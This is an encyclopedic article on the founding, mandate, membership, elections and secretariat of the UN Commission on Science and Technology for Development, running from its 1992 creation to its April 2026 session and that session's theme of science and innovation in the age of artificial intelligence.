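# The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development: founding, mandate and structure

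## How the Commission was created in 1992 and 1993

The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) is a United Nations body in which governments discuss how science and technology can support development, particularly in poorer countries, and recommend policies. It has 43 member States and advises the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) and, through it, the General Assembly. It meets every year in Geneva, where staff of the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD, now called UN Trade and Development) serve as its secretariat. Since 2006 it has also reviewed the follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society, held in 2003 and 2005. The Commission that the UN created in 1992 was larger, met every two years and was based in New York.

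The General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), two principal organs of the UN, both helped create the Commission. Every member State has a seat in the Assembly. ECOSOC deals with economic and social questions and consists of 54 States that the Assembly elects for three-year terms. Both organs set up subsidiary bodies to prepare their work. ECOSOC's include functional commissions, which are standing bodies of States that each advise it on one subject. In its report for 1992, ECOSOC listed its functional commissions, among them the Statistical Commission with 24 member States and the Commission on Human Rights with 53, separately from its "expert bodies", whose members are named individuals.

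### The Vienna programme and its committees

The Commission replaced two committees that served the Vienna Programme of Action on Science and Technology for Development. Governments adopted the programme at a UN conference held in Vienna from 20 to 31 August 1979. The UN report on the conference traces it to a General Assembly decision of September 1975. One of the conference's main objectives was to strengthen the technological capacity of developing countries so that they could apply science and technology to their own development. The programme's three basic goals were to build up the "endogenous capacity" of developing countries, meaning their own ability to choose, adapt and develop technology; to restructure international relations in science and technology; and to strengthen the UN's role in the field.

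On 19 December 1979, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 34/218, *United Nations Conference on Science and Technology for Development* (1979). The Assembly endorsed the programme and established an Intergovernmental Committee on Science and Technology for Development to steer it. Any State could be a full member of the Committee, which was to meet once a year and report to the Assembly through ECOSOC. The Assembly also asked for a Centre for Science and Technology for Development within the UN Secretariat and founded a Financing System, starting with an interim fund for which it hoped to raise at least $250 million in voluntary contributions over 1980 and 1981. It regretted that governments had left some important questions open in Vienna, and it referred those questions to the new Committee.

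The Intergovernmental Committee could seek scientific advice from an existing expert group, whose terms of reference the Assembly invited the Committee to reconsider. By 1991 an Advisory Committee on Science and Technology for Development filled this role. The Intergovernmental Committee appointed individuals to the Advisory Committee, which reported to it on subjects such as environmentally sound technology.

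By 1991, few people defended the results of the Vienna Programme. The United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Committee on Science and Technology for Development* (1991) covers the Committee's eleventh session, held in New York with representatives of 89 States. The session's chairman, Ladislav Kovac of Czechoslovakia, told them that the Programme had fallen short of expectations and that they needed to find out why its practical measures had failed. The UN's Director-General for Development and International Economic Cooperation said that the results had disappointed developing and industrialized countries alike, and that the gap between them in science and technology was still growing. Ghana's representative, speaking for the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, argued that technology transfer through multilateral agencies and bilateral donors had been inadequate.

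Coordination was also a problem. Many UN agencies ran their own science and technology programmes, and an inter-agency Task Force was supposed to coordinate them. Its chairman told the Committee that agencies had often come to coordinating meetings "without the wish to be coordinated".

None of this amounted to a call to abolish the Committee. The Group of 77 reaffirmed the Vienna goals and described the Committee as an important forum, and delegates planned a twelfth session for 1993. Later accounts link the abolition more firmly to disappointment with the programme. The STEPS Centre's *UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, which draws on a 1997 UNCTAD note, says that the Assembly abolished the "Vienna institutions" after expressing this disappointment. In 1992 the Assembly gave broader grounds. It was reviewing its own subsidiary bodies and those of the Economic and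 Social Council to avoid duplication and make the UN's economic and social machinery more effective. Both reasons probably counted, since the review provided the occasion and the programme's poor results left it with few defenders.

### Which organ did what

The General Assembly took the first step on 13 April 1992, when it adopted resolution 46/235, *Restructuring and revitalization of the United Nations* (1992). An annex to the resolution provided for turning the Intergovernmental Committee and its Advisory Committee into a functional commission of ECOSOC, and set the new body's name, size and working terms.

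The Assembly could close the Intergovernmental Committee itself because the Committee was its subsidiary, but ECOSOC had to establish the new Commission because functional commissions belong to ECOSOC. According to the UN Secretary-General's October progress report, *Restructuring and revitalization of the United Nations* (1992), resolution 46/235 contained the authority to discontinue the old Committee and a mandate for ECOSOC to create its successor, and ECOSOC then "formally established" the Commission.

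The UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) established the Commission on 30 April 1992, in decision 1992/218. One of its vice-presidents, José Lino Guerrero of the Philippines, introduced the draft and revised it orally. The United Kingdom proposed an amendment, and the Council adopted the text as revised and amended. In a second decision that day, *Resumption of the organizational session* (1992), ECOSOC described the Commission as one of three bodies that the General Assembly "had requested it to establish".

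The UN Economic and Social Council then divided the Commission's 53 seats among the UN's regional groups in *Regional allocation of seats in the three new subsidiary bodies* (1992). The decision is dated 29 May, although the Secretary-General's report gives 22 May. African States received 13 seats, Asian States 11, Latin American and Caribbean States 10, Eastern European States 6, and Western European and other States 13.

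On 31 July 1992, the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) adopted resolution 1992/62, *Establishment of new subsidiary bodies of the Economic and Social Council*. Despite the title, ECOSOC used the resolution to reaffirm the mandates of bodies formally established three months earlier, rather than to create new ones, and to approve the provisional agendas for their first sessions. It also asked these bodies to propose future work that took account of Agenda 21, the action plan from that summer's UN conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro.

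The General Assembly decided that there would be a Commission and on what terms, and ECOSOC then established it. Accounts that credit only one of the two bodies are therefore only partly right. The United Nations' *Science and technology* (1992), a chapter of the organization's yearbook, correctly states that ECOSOC established the Commission "as decided by the General Assembly".

### The founding terms

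Under the annex to resolution 46/235, the Commission had 53 members, which ECOSOC elected for four years. It was to meet in New York for two weeks every two years. The UN would pay the travel expenses of one representative from each member State. The Commission would report to ECOSOC "with policy options and recommendations", and the Secretariat's Department of Economic and Social Development would provide staff support.

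The largest change from the old Committee was in membership, which had been open to every State and was now limited to a fixed number of elected seats. The Commission also ranked one step lower, because it reported to ECOSOC, whereas the Committee had reported through ECOSOC to the Assembly. The timetable changed less than the 1979 plan suggests. The Assembly had planned annual meetings that year, but by 1991 the Committee was already meeting every second year, for about two weeks.

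The UN Economic and Social Council's *Elections* (1992) lists 36 States that the Council elected to the Commission on 30 and 31 July for terms starting on 1 January 1993, which left 17 seats still to be filled. Latin American and Caribbean States took all ten of their seats, but African States took only five of 13, and Western European and other States seven of 13. The Council had similar problems more widely that year. The UN Secretary-General reported that in many cases regional groups had been unable to offer a full slate of candidates at the April elections.

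The same annex provided for two other bodies, a Committee on Natural Resources and a committee on energy, including renewable sources. They shared the Commission's timetable, its four-year terms and its duty to report to ECOSOC, but each consisted of 24 experts from different countries who served in their personal capacities. Governments nominated the experts and ECOSOC elected them, and they had to possess "the necessary qualifications and professional or scientific knowledge". The UN paid them a daily allowance as well as travel. In its election decision, ECOSOC named Malin Falkenmark of Sweden and 13 other people for the Committee on Natural Resources, but listed countries for the Commission.

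Delegates to the Commission therefore represented governments, and the Commission's own terms set no scientific qualification for them, though the Assembly's general guidelines did ask that experts on any subsidiary body be qualified. To replace the Advisory Committee's expertise, the Assembly provided for ad hoc panels or workshops, small groups that would meet between sessions to examine specific issues. It told the Commission to settle the funding and format of these panels at its first session, and suggested the Advisory Committee's practice as a model.

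### The original mandate

Anyone who looks in the annex for the Commission's tasks will find only a cross-reference. Its "primary programme objective" is "as stipulated in General Assembly resolutions 34/218 and 41/183". The substance lies mostly in the first of these, the resolution of December 1979, in which the UN General Assembly gave the Intergovernmental Committee eight functions:

1. formulating policy guidelines to harmonize the scientific and technological policies of UN bodies;
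2. improving the links between those bodies, so that they carried out the Vienna Programme in a coordinated way;
3. identifying priorities within the programme;
4. preparing an operational plan for it;
5. monitoring science and technology activities across the UN;
6. promoting the mobilization of resources for the programme;
7. initiating arrangements for the early identification and assessment of new technologies that might harm development or be important to it, and for strengthening the capacities of developing countries;
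8. giving directives and policy guidance to the Financing System.

Most of this managerial list concerns the UN's own programmes and money, and only the seventh function is mainly about technology itself. The list was also written for a committee of all States, when a large fund was expected. By 1991 the financial arm was a UN Fund for Science and Technology for Development, housed in the UN Development Programme, and the Committee was asking for a "coalition of resources" from domestic, bilateral and multilateral sources. The annex cites resolution 34/218 and resolution 41/183, of 8 December 1986, as sources of the programme objective and as part of the framework for the expert panels, but it does not restate the terms of either. In July 1992 ECOSOC likewise reaffirmed the mandate by referring to earlier resolutions.

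Summaries of the Commission's purpose usually quote the statement that the UN established it to give the Assembly and ECOSOC "high-level advice". UNCTAD's *Mandate and Institutional Background* says the Commission was to do this through analysis and policy recommendations, so that the two bodies could guide the UN's future work and agree on common policies. The wording goes back to resolution 46/235, which uses the phrase "high quality advice" in its general principles for the whole restructuring. That principle applies to all subsidiary bodies, including the two expert committees. It describes how a subsidiary body should serve its parent organs but does not specify what the Commission should work on. UNCTAD's page also gives the Commission a subject mandate, which is to be a forum for examining science and technology questions, advancing the understanding of policy, and formulating recommendations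 and guidelines within the UN system. This mandate is much more modest than the functions of 1979, which included an operational plan and directives to a fund.

### The first session and the move to UNCTAD

The Commission first met in New York from 12 to 23 April 1993 (UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, *Draft report*, 1993). At that session it drafted a resolution for the General Assembly listing its grievances. On 30 July, the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) sent the draft to the Assembly "for further consideration" in resolution 1993/75 (*Programme of work for 1994-1995 in the field of science and technology*, 1993), so it passed on the Commission's demands without adopting them as its own.

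The members wanted an efficient secretariat unit under integrated management, with resources to match its functions. They asked the Secretary-General to clarify what each part of the Secretariat did, naming two departments in New York, UNCTAD and the regional commissions. They complained that documents for the session had come out late, a "regrettable experience" they did not wish to repeat. They also worried about a proposal to abolish the inter-agency Task Force. The Task Force therefore still existed, although the STEPS Centre's account wrongly lists it among the bodies that had disappeared before the Commission's creation.

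The request most relevant to the Commission's later work was for money to convene at least four panels or workshops between sessions, which would contribute "independent, specialized and expert advice". The UN Secretary-General's *Sustainable development and international economic cooperation* (1995) describes three panels that met on substantive themes: technology for small-scale economic activity among people on low incomes, the gender implications of science and technology, and land management. Another ad hoc panel studied the links between national research systems and industry.

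It is unclear how independent the panels were, because the Secretary-General's report describes them as groups of Commission members. The gender group, however, combined eight men who were national delegates with eight women who were experts in the subject, and it worked for eighteen months, according to a passage by G. Oldham that the STEPS Centre quotes.

During 1992 the Centre for Science and Technology for Development merged into the Department of Economic and Social Development, the department named in the Commission's founding terms. According to UNCTAD, it became responsible for servicing the Commission in July 1993. The UN Secretary-General later explained that UNCTAD had taken over most of the former Centre's functions after the Secretariat was reorganized that year.

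The recorded reasons for the move are general. In October 1992 the UN Secretary-General announced that the next phases of reorganization would seek a better balance between work at headquarters and work that the regional commissions and UN programmes could do best, according to the "comparative advantage" of each. This explains why tasks were leaving New York, but not why science and technology went to UNCTAD. One plausible reason is that UNCTAD already worked on technology transfer and had been holding consultations on a code of conduct for it. The Commission's call for a single, stronger unit may also have helped, although its members had not asked for a move to Geneva.

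In December 1993 the Assembly endorsed the resolutions and decisions that ECOSOC had adopted on the basis of the Commission's first session, and asked the Secretary-General to carry out the science and technology programme planned for 1994 and 1995. The Commission met again from 15 to 24 May 1995 to examine the panels' findings (*Report on the Second Session*, 1995). Its first session was in New York, and it has met in Geneva since then.

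## The 2006 reform and the 43 member States

The Commission had 53 seats when UNCTAD took over its secretariat in 1993. ECOSOC cut the number to 33 in 1998 and raised it to 43 in 2006. The 2006 reform also gave the Commission another mandate, to review how the UN system and governments were following up on the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS).

### The cut to 33 seats

*Further measures for the restructuring and revitalization of the United Nations*, ECOSOC resolution 1998/46 of 31 July 1998, cut the Commission's membership. ECOSOC kept the body as a functional commission with UNCTAD as its secretariat, and encouraged it to concentrate on technology transfer and on building capacity in developing countries. The cut was part of a wider set of changes. The General Assembly had told ECOSOC in resolutions of 1996 and 1997 to review its subsidiary bodies, and ECOSOC also merged the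 two expert committees, on energy and on natural resources, that were created in the same restructuring as the Commission.

ECOSOC's general aims were to streamline its subsidiary bodies and save money, and it recorded no reason specific to the Commission. According to the United Nations press release *Economic and Social Council Reconstitutes Four Subsidiary Bodies* (1998), the package would save an estimated $152,900 over 1998 and 1999. Anwarul Chowdhury of Bangladesh, the Council vice-president who had led the negotiations, presented the saving as evidence that the Council was "putting our own house in order". The Council adopted the text without a vote, although Japan's delegate thought the measures fell short of expectations.

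A companion resolution, ECOSOC's *Further measures for the restructuring and revitalization of the UN* (1998), ended all memberships on 31 December 1998 and called new elections for the 33 seats. To stagger the terms, ECOSOC arranged to draw lots so that 16 members would serve two years and the other 17 would serve four. The smaller Commission was still hard to fill. In *Decision 1998/202 D* (1998), ECOSOC elected only 24 States for terms starting in January 1999. Tunisia was the only African State elected, although African States had eight seats.

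### Why ECOSOC reviewed the Commission in 2006

WSIS was a UN summit on information and communication technologies and the "digital divide", the gap between people who can use them and people who cannot. Governments met in Geneva from 10 to 12 December 2003 and adopted a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action with 11 "action lines", or fields of work, such as access to information and e-learning. They met again in Tunis from 16 to 18 November 2005 and added a political commitment and the Tunis Agenda, which deals with finance, Internet governance and follow-up to the summit.

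The follow-up needed a body of governments to check on progress. Governments had agreed that it should not require any new operational bodies, so they turned to an existing one. In paragraph 105 of the Tunis Agenda, they asked ECOSOC to oversee follow-up across the UN system. They also asked it to use its 2006 session to review the Commission's mandate, agenda and composition and to consider strengthening the Commission, "taking into account the multi-stakeholder approach". This approach was the summit's practice of involving business, civil society and international organizations alongside governments. The General Assembly endorsed the Tunis documents and made the same request of ECOSOC in resolution 60/252 of 27 March 2006.

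ECOSOC's *Provisional summary record of the 22nd meeting* (2008) shows that delegations meeting in Geneva on 10 July 2006 disagreed about how much this request had settled. South Africa, for the Group of 77 and China, wanted to raise the membership from 33 to 47, the size of the new Human Rights Council, and to double the length of the annual session to ten working days. The United States opposed using resources for more members or longer meetings. Its delegate was surprised that the Commission had done so much work on "a mandate it had not in fact received", and saw at most a limited role for the Commission, perhaps in helping with reports to ECOSOC.

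The American delegate argued, in part, that the Commission was a group of scientific experts and should stick to scientific and technical questions. The delegate warned that policy negotiations there could reopen principles that national leaders had already agreed at the summit. Cuba replied that paragraph 105 had settled the matter and that the Council only had to carry it out. Cuba was right that governments had already named the Commission, but they had asked the Council only to "consider" strengthening it, which left its size and powers open.

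Delegations split differently over the participation of non-State actors. The European Union wanted ECOSOC to study how other functional commissions involved them. The Russian Federation insisted on the Council's existing rules of procedure, and the Group of 77 stressed that the Commission was intergovernmental but accepted that the private sector might take part. A conference of non-governmental organizations (NGOs) pointed out that only 10 per cent of the civil society bodies accredited to WSIS were NGOs with consultative status, which lets an NGO attend ECOSOC meetings. It asked for a two-year interim arrangement while the rest applied for that status.

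### What ECOSOC decided

On 28 July 2006 the Council adopted resolution 2006/46, ECOSOC's *Follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society* (2006). It made the Commission its "focal point" for the system-wide follow-up to WSIS, with three tasks:

1. to review and assess progress, internationally and regionally, on the summit's action lines, recommendations and commitments;
2. to share good practices and lessons, and to identify obstacles and ways to overcome them;
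3. to promote dialogue and partnerships that help to achieve the summit's goals and put information technology to use for development.

The Commission was to advise ECOSOC on the results, including by making recommendations, which was a broader role than the reporting one the United States had proposed. Its tasks were still review and discussion. The job of running projects stayed with UN agencies, chiefly the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Development Programme, which led the implementation of the action lines.

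ECOSOC also kept the Commission's "original mandate on science and technology for development" in force. The Commission has had two mandates since then, only one of which is confined to information technology. At the July debate, UNCTAD's deputy head had argued for this breadth, citing nanotechnology and biotechnology as subjects the Commission might take up.

ECOSOC recommended that the Commission let the private sector, civil society and international organizations contribute to its deliberations within their areas of competence, but decided to preserve the Commission's "intergovernmental nature". NGOs with WSIS accreditation but no consultative status could attend the next two meetings if the Council approved them, on the understanding that they would apply for that status in the meantime. This was close to what the NGOs had requested. Business entities could also take part on an exceptional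 basis, with the Council's approval.

The Council reached consensus on the text, as ECOSOC's *Provisional summary record of the 43rd meeting* (2006) shows. Latvia, attending as an observer, added the words "including the private sector" to the clause on business. The United States joined the consensus on the understanding that business and other stakeholders would be fully involved in the WSIS work. The Council's secretary put the cost of the larger membership at $42,000 for 2007, which the existing budget could absorb.

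In July 2006, ECOSOC mandated the Commission to serve as the WSIS focal point. Some official descriptions wrongly date this mandate to 2005, the year of the Tunis summit. UNCTAD, for example, writes that the Commission has held it "since 2005".

### From 33 seats to 43

The ten new seats were a compromise between the 14 that the Group of 77 had wanted and the American position. In July 2006 ECOSOC set only the total and the principle of "balanced and equitable geographical distribution". It divided the seats among the five regional groups on 15 December, in decision 2006/267, *Enlargement of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development* (2006).

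| Regional group | 1992 | 1998 | Added in 2006 | Present seats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| African States | 13 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Asian (now Asia-Pacific) States | 11 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Eastern European States | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Latin American and Caribbean States | 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Western European and other States | 13 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | **53** | **33** | **10** | **43** |

UNCTAD's current membership page (2026) confirms the present split. Neither change altered the regional balance much. African States had as many seats as Western European and other States in 1992 and 1998, and the enlargement gave them one more seat than that group. The "other States" include Australia, Canada, Israel and the United States.

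ECOSOC scheduled the election of the ten new members for February 2007. To fit them into the existing rotation, it drew lots region by region to decide which of the current terms each would share.

### How States win a seat

The 54 members of ECOSOC elect the Commission's members. Each seat belongs to a regional group and carries a four-year term. About half the terms end every two years, with 23 expiring on 31 December 2026 and 20 on 31 December 2028.

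When a group has no more candidates than vacancies, the Council elects its candidates by acclamation, which means that the president proposes them together and nobody objects. Most elections go this way because the groups often agree on their candidates beforehand. Otherwise, the Council holds a secret ballot. ECOSOC's *Summary record of the 12th meeting* (2024) shows both methods in the elections of 9 April 2024. The Council elected 16 States from four groups by acclamation, but Eastern Europe had three candidates for two seats. In the ballot, 53 Council members voted, so a candidate needed 27 votes. Estonia received 46 and Poland 36, while the Russian Federation received 22 and lost its place on the Commission.

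Two seats stayed open after that meeting. Germany took one by acclamation in July 2024. Later that year, the Council elected Guatemala to the other by secret ballot for a full term from 1 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Economic and Social Council Elects Members of Subsidiary Organs*.

The most recent elections, for terms from 2027 to 2030, began on 8 April 2026. According to UNCTAD, the Council elected 16 States by acclamation, among them China, India, Kenya and Ukraine. It elected the five members from Western European and other States by secret ballot: Australia, France, Israel, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Latin American States had four seats to fill, but only Chile and Ecuador won seats that day. Cuba took a third on 21 July, which left one vacant. A regional group with too few candidates keeps its unfilled seats, so the Commission can begin a year with fewer than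 43 members.

Members may serve more than one term, and many do. Of the 20 States on UNCTAD's earlier membership list whose terms ended in 2024, 12 were re-elected, including Guatemala. In the 2026 round, ten of the 23 outgoing members had been re-elected by 21 July. Belarus, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan left at the end of 2024 and will return in 2027. Canada and the United States were not elected for 2027, so both will leave the Commission at the end of 2026.

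The table gives the membership for 2026, with the States that take over the expiring seats on 1 January 2027.

| Regional group | Term ends 31 December 2026 | Term ends 31 December 2028 | Elected for 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African States | Algeria, Botswana, Djibouti, Egypt, Rwanda, Tanzania | Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gambia, Zambia | Djibouti, Kenya, Libya, Malawi, Nigeria, Uganda |
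| Asia-Pacific States | China, India, Oman, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Philippines | China, India, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan |
| Eastern European States | Hungary, Latvia, Romania | Estonia, Poland | Belarus, Latvia, Ukraine |
| Latin American and Caribbean States | Belize, Colombia, Cuba, Ecuador | Brazil, Guatemala, Paraguay, Peru | Chile, Cuba, Ecuador (one seat vacant on 21 July 2026) |
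| Western European and other States | Canada, France, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States | Austria, Finland, Germany, Portugal, Switzerland | Australia, France, Israel, Türkiye, United Kingdom |

Governments choose whom to send. UNCTAD calls these delegates "experts" and expects them to be qualified, repeating the words the General Assembly used in 1992 for the two expert committees.

### Observers and other participants

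A State without a seat can attend as an observer and speak. According to the Commission's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026), South Africa's science minister joined the ministerial round table at the April 2026 session, although South Africa had left the Commission at the end of 2024. The Russian Federation spoke in the debate on WSIS two years after losing the vote for a seat. Italy, also an observer, spoke for the European Union and its member States, several of which have seats of their own. The State of Palestine also took part.

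Non-governmental participants spoke in the same debate, including the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the Internet's naming system. The head of IT for Change, an Indian NGO, sat on the panel that opened the discussion. Outsiders can therefore influence delegates and, through them, the content of a text, but the 43 member States decide whether to adopt it.

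### The Bureau

The Commission's Bureau, made up of a Chair and four Vice-Chairs, has one officer from each regional group. It steers the work during a session and in the months before it. The chair rotates among the groups. At the end of each session, the Commission normally elects the Bureau for the next one so that the officers can oversee the preparations.

At the close of the previous session, the Commission had elected only three Vice-Chairs for the twenty-ninth session, from Brazil, Gambia and Switzerland, and left the Asia-Pacific and Eastern European places open. Muhammadou Kah of Gambia therefore opened the twenty-ninth session on 20 April 2026 as interim Chair. The Commission then elected Zhang Xian of China as Chair and Karin Voodla of Estonia as the fourth Vice-Chair. On 24 April it elected a full Bureau for the thirtieth session in 2027, with Ivars Pundurs of Latvia as Chair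 and Zhang and the officers from Brazil, Gambia and Switzerland as Vice-Chairs. Earlier that month, ECOSOC had elected China and Latvia to the new terms they needed to be members in 2027.

### The review of ECOSOC's subsidiary bodies

The review of 2025 and 2026 has not changed the Commission's size or mandate. It goes back to an exercise that Lachezara Stoeva of Bulgaria, then a vice-president of ECOSOC, led in 2022. Stoeva (2022) drafted recommendations for making the functional commissions and expert bodies more useful, and proposed that ECOSOC check at its 2026 session how far they had carried these out. Her guiding principles included respect for existing mandates and no added cost. One passage in her draft, still in brackets, described the Commission as the place for governments to develop policy guidance on science and technology, and a separate UN forum as the place for all stakeholders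 to debate it. This passage would only have clarified the Commission's role "within its mandates".

*ECOSOC President Outlines 2026 Session Priorities for Delivering Better* (2025), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), reports that ECOSOC's president, Lok Bahadur Thapa of Nepal, listed the review among the year's processes when the 2026 session opened in July 2025. The General Assembly was reviewing ECOSOC itself in the same period. In those talks, Japan asked the Council to make better use of its functional commissions' work in its own resolutions, according to IISD's *Member States Exchange Views on ECOSOC HLPF Review Draft Elements Paper*.

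The Assembly concluded its review on 24 July 2026. IISD's *UNGA Completes 2026 Reviews of ECOSOC and HLPF* (2026) explains that, under the outcome, ECOSOC is to review the subsidiary bodies again in 2027. ECOSOC has continued to fill the Commission's seats on the existing pattern, and the Commission still cites resolution 2006/46 as the source of its WSIS mandate.

Any attempt to shrink or merge the Commission in 2027 would probably meet resistance from developing countries. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, told the Assembly in the *Statement in explanation of position* (2026) that only governments may review mandates, and that they must do so case by case. It added that findings of duplication should rest on accurate data and should not weaken mandates that matter to developing countries.

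## From theme to annual session in 2025–2026

The Commission's working year starts in April, when members end one annual session by choosing a priority theme for the next. The UNCTAD secretariat then researches the theme, an intersessional panel discusses it in the autumn, and a report in the UN Secretary-General's name goes to the following session. The Commission followed this order in 2025 and 2026, but lost one of its two themes because the UN was short of cash.

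### How the Commission chose its theme

At the closing plenary of its twenty-eighth session, on 11 April 2025, the Commission adopted two themes for 2026, "Leveraging national innovation systems to accelerate progress in addressing national development challenges" and "Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence". The session report by UN CSTD mentions no vote on the themes, although members voted on two resolutions that day. Members placed both themes in a provisional agenda and sent it to ECOSOC. ECOSOC approved the agenda on 29 July in decision 2025/326, according to UN CSTD's *Provisional annotated agenda and organization of work* (2026).

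Neither official account of the session shows which governments proposed the themes or what alternatives they considered. Kah (2025), in *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, told ECOSOC that the session report covered only the actions taken because of lower word limits for UN documents. The secretariat's longer account, UNCTAD's *Summary of the discussions* (2025), covers the debates but not the choice of themes.

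The General Assembly and ECOSOC had already narrowed the choice of theme. In resolution 73/17, the Assembly had asked the Commission to keep considering how rapid technological changes, including artificial intelligence (AI), affect the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015 and aim to reach by 2030. The Commission also wanted its findings to be useful to ECOSOC and to the high-level political forum, the yearly UN meeting that reviews progress on the goals. UNCTAD's research may also have influenced the choice. Its head presented the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, on AI and development, at the April 2025 session.

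The Commission had already discussed AI, among other technologies, in 2020 and 2022, according to the page *Commission on Science and Technology for Development* by Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory.

### Two themes become one

eTrade for all's announcement of the autumn panel, *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 2025-2026 Inter-sessional Panel* (2025), listed both themes for the meeting of 17 November. It probably reproduces an early version of UNCTAD's own text. UNCTAD's official notice of 25 August, *Commission on Science and Technology for Development Intersessional panel* (2025), listed only AI.

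UN CSTD explained in the annotated agenda of February 2026 that the Bureau had agreed to take a single theme "due to the impact of the liquidity crisis", the UN's shortage of cash when member States pay their contributions late or not at all. The Bureau's few officers thus dropped a subject that the full Commission had adopted. They must have decided by 25 August, less than four weeks after ECOSOC approved the agenda, when the Bureau had no elected Chair.

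It is unclear why they kept AI rather than innovation systems. The two subjects overlap, and some of the year's work still covered the dropped theme. The report on AI is largely about innovation policy, and at the panel UNCTAD held a side event on science parks in national innovation systems.

### The panel of 17 November 2025

The panel shrank as well. The previous one had lasted two days, 21 and 22 October 2024, according to UNCTAD's *Report on the intersessional panel meeting* (2025). For 2025, an early timetable, UN CSTD's *CSTD 2025-2026 Inter-sessional Panel* (2025), reserved 30 and 31 October. The secretariat instead convened the panel for one day in Geneva, on 17 November. (The annotated agenda misdates it to 17 October.)

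UNCTAD opened the meeting to all States, members or not, and to international organizations, companies, academics and accredited civil society groups. UN CSTD's *Programme* (2025) lists the planned speakers but not everyone who attended. Kah was to open the meeting as interim Chair, and Zhang Xian of China, the designated next Chair, was to moderate the morning on AI.

The programme listed an UNCTAD economist to introduce the theme and Ritu Agarwal of Johns Hopkins University, a member of the Commission's Gender Advisory Board, to give the main presentation. The three discussants were from the International Labour Organization, Beijing Normal University and ETH Zurich.

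The afternoon programme covered WSIS and data. It included time for delegates to question Suela Janina of Albania, one of the two diplomats leading negotiations on the General Assembly's 20-year review of the summit. The Assembly adopted the outcome of the review a month later, on 17 December. Delegates were also due to hear about plans for carrying out the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in 2024, and about the Commission's working group on data governance.

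The secretariat had begun work on the AI theme well before the panel. It asked governments and UN bodies for examples of AI in science and innovation, as its letter to UNESCO (2025) shows. Seventeen governments replied, including the Russian Federation, which was no longer a member. The secretariat used these replies and the research literature to draft an issues paper for the panel to discuss, UNCTAD's *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* (2025).

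After the panel, the secretariat turned this material into the Secretary-General's report, the United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), dated 9 February. The report draws on the issues paper, the panel's findings and recommendations, and contributions from governments and UN bodies. None of the recommendations is attributed to the panel, so it is hard to tell how much the panel changed. The report has the same three parts, in the same order, as the slides the secretariat brought to the panel, UNCTAD's *Science, Technology and Innovation in the Age of AI* (2025). The secretariat had therefore settled the framework in advance, and the panel could at most have influenced its content.

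### What the report on AI found

The main finding is that AI can speed up every stage of research and development, from forming ideas to bringing products to market, but that poor data, opaque models and results that others cannot reproduce limit its value. The United Nations also warned that AI could be misused, breach privacy and weaken the skills of researchers who rely on it. It advised developing countries to adopt national AI strategies, update patent and copyright law, and use "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test new products under supervision before full rules apply. It advised other countries and international organizations to share data and open-source tools, train policymakers and align ethical guidelines more closely.

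The report is more useful as a catalogue of policies than as evidence that they work. It cites sandboxes in Brazil and Kenya, a research fund in Türkiye and training in Ecuador, but gives hardly any results for them. Most of the studies it cites on AI in research date from 2022 to 2024, so they were old for this field when delegates met in April 2026.

### What the secretariat does and who pays for it

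UNCTAD's Science, Technology and Innovation for Development Section, part of the Division on Technology and Logistics, serves the Commission. Liping Zhang was the section's chief in 2026. UNCTAD's notice of the April session, *Commission on Science and Technology for Development Twenty-ninth session* (2026), lists Zhang and the head of the branch above the section as contacts but gives no staff numbers or budget.

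Besides the theme report, the section prepares a yearly report on WSIS from material that UN agencies and regional commissions send in. It also registers participants, organizes the meetings and writes summaries of the debates. These summaries matter more now that the official reports are so short.

The secretariat also runs technical cooperation projects that follow up on the Commission's work, often with money from outside the regular UN budget. According to UNCTAD, Portugal contributed to a project on satellite data for city planning, with workshops in the Azores, Brazil and South Africa. A UN trust fund paid for a project on science and technology parks in Asia and Africa from April 2023 to April 2026. The United Kingdom helped pay for the consultations behind the secretariat's 20-year review of WSIS.

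In one pilot project, for example, UNCTAD gave Seychelles, South Africa and Zambia a method and advice for technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects before a country adopts it widely. Each country set up a steering committee and an expert group, which chose the technology to assess. Seychelles chose agrivoltaics, the use of the same land for crops and solar panels. The secretariat reported that the time needed was hard to predict, that marginalized groups were difficult to reach, and that an assessment needed high-level political support.

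Money also affects who can attend meetings in Geneva. The UN no longer guarantees members the travel expenses it promised in 1992. In 2026 UNCTAD offered them air tickets only "depending on the availability of funding", and observers had to pay for their own travel. Many governments can send diplomats already posted to Geneva, but a specialist from a poor country's science ministry may be unable to attend.

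### The session of 20 to 24 April 2026

The twenty-ninth session drew over 700 registered participants from 95 countries, according to UN CSTD's *Statement by the Chair of the 29th session of the CSTD* (2026). It took place in person only, with interpretation in the UN's six official languages.

On Monday morning the Commission completed its Bureau. One of the Vice-Chairs, Peter Major of Hungary, had died after his election in April 2025. The Commission then held a ministerial round table on how science and technology could advance the Sustainable Development Goals. It lists nine ministers and other senior officials who took part. Three were full ministers, from Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa. The participants described national policies, and the Commission offered the discussion as its contribution to that year's high-level political forum.

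The debate on AI took one afternoon. It began with the Secretary-General's report and then turned to other UN work on AI. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia described their preparations for the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance, a UN meeting planned for Geneva in July. The UN's envoy for digital technologies spoke about the plans of a new international scientific panel on AI.

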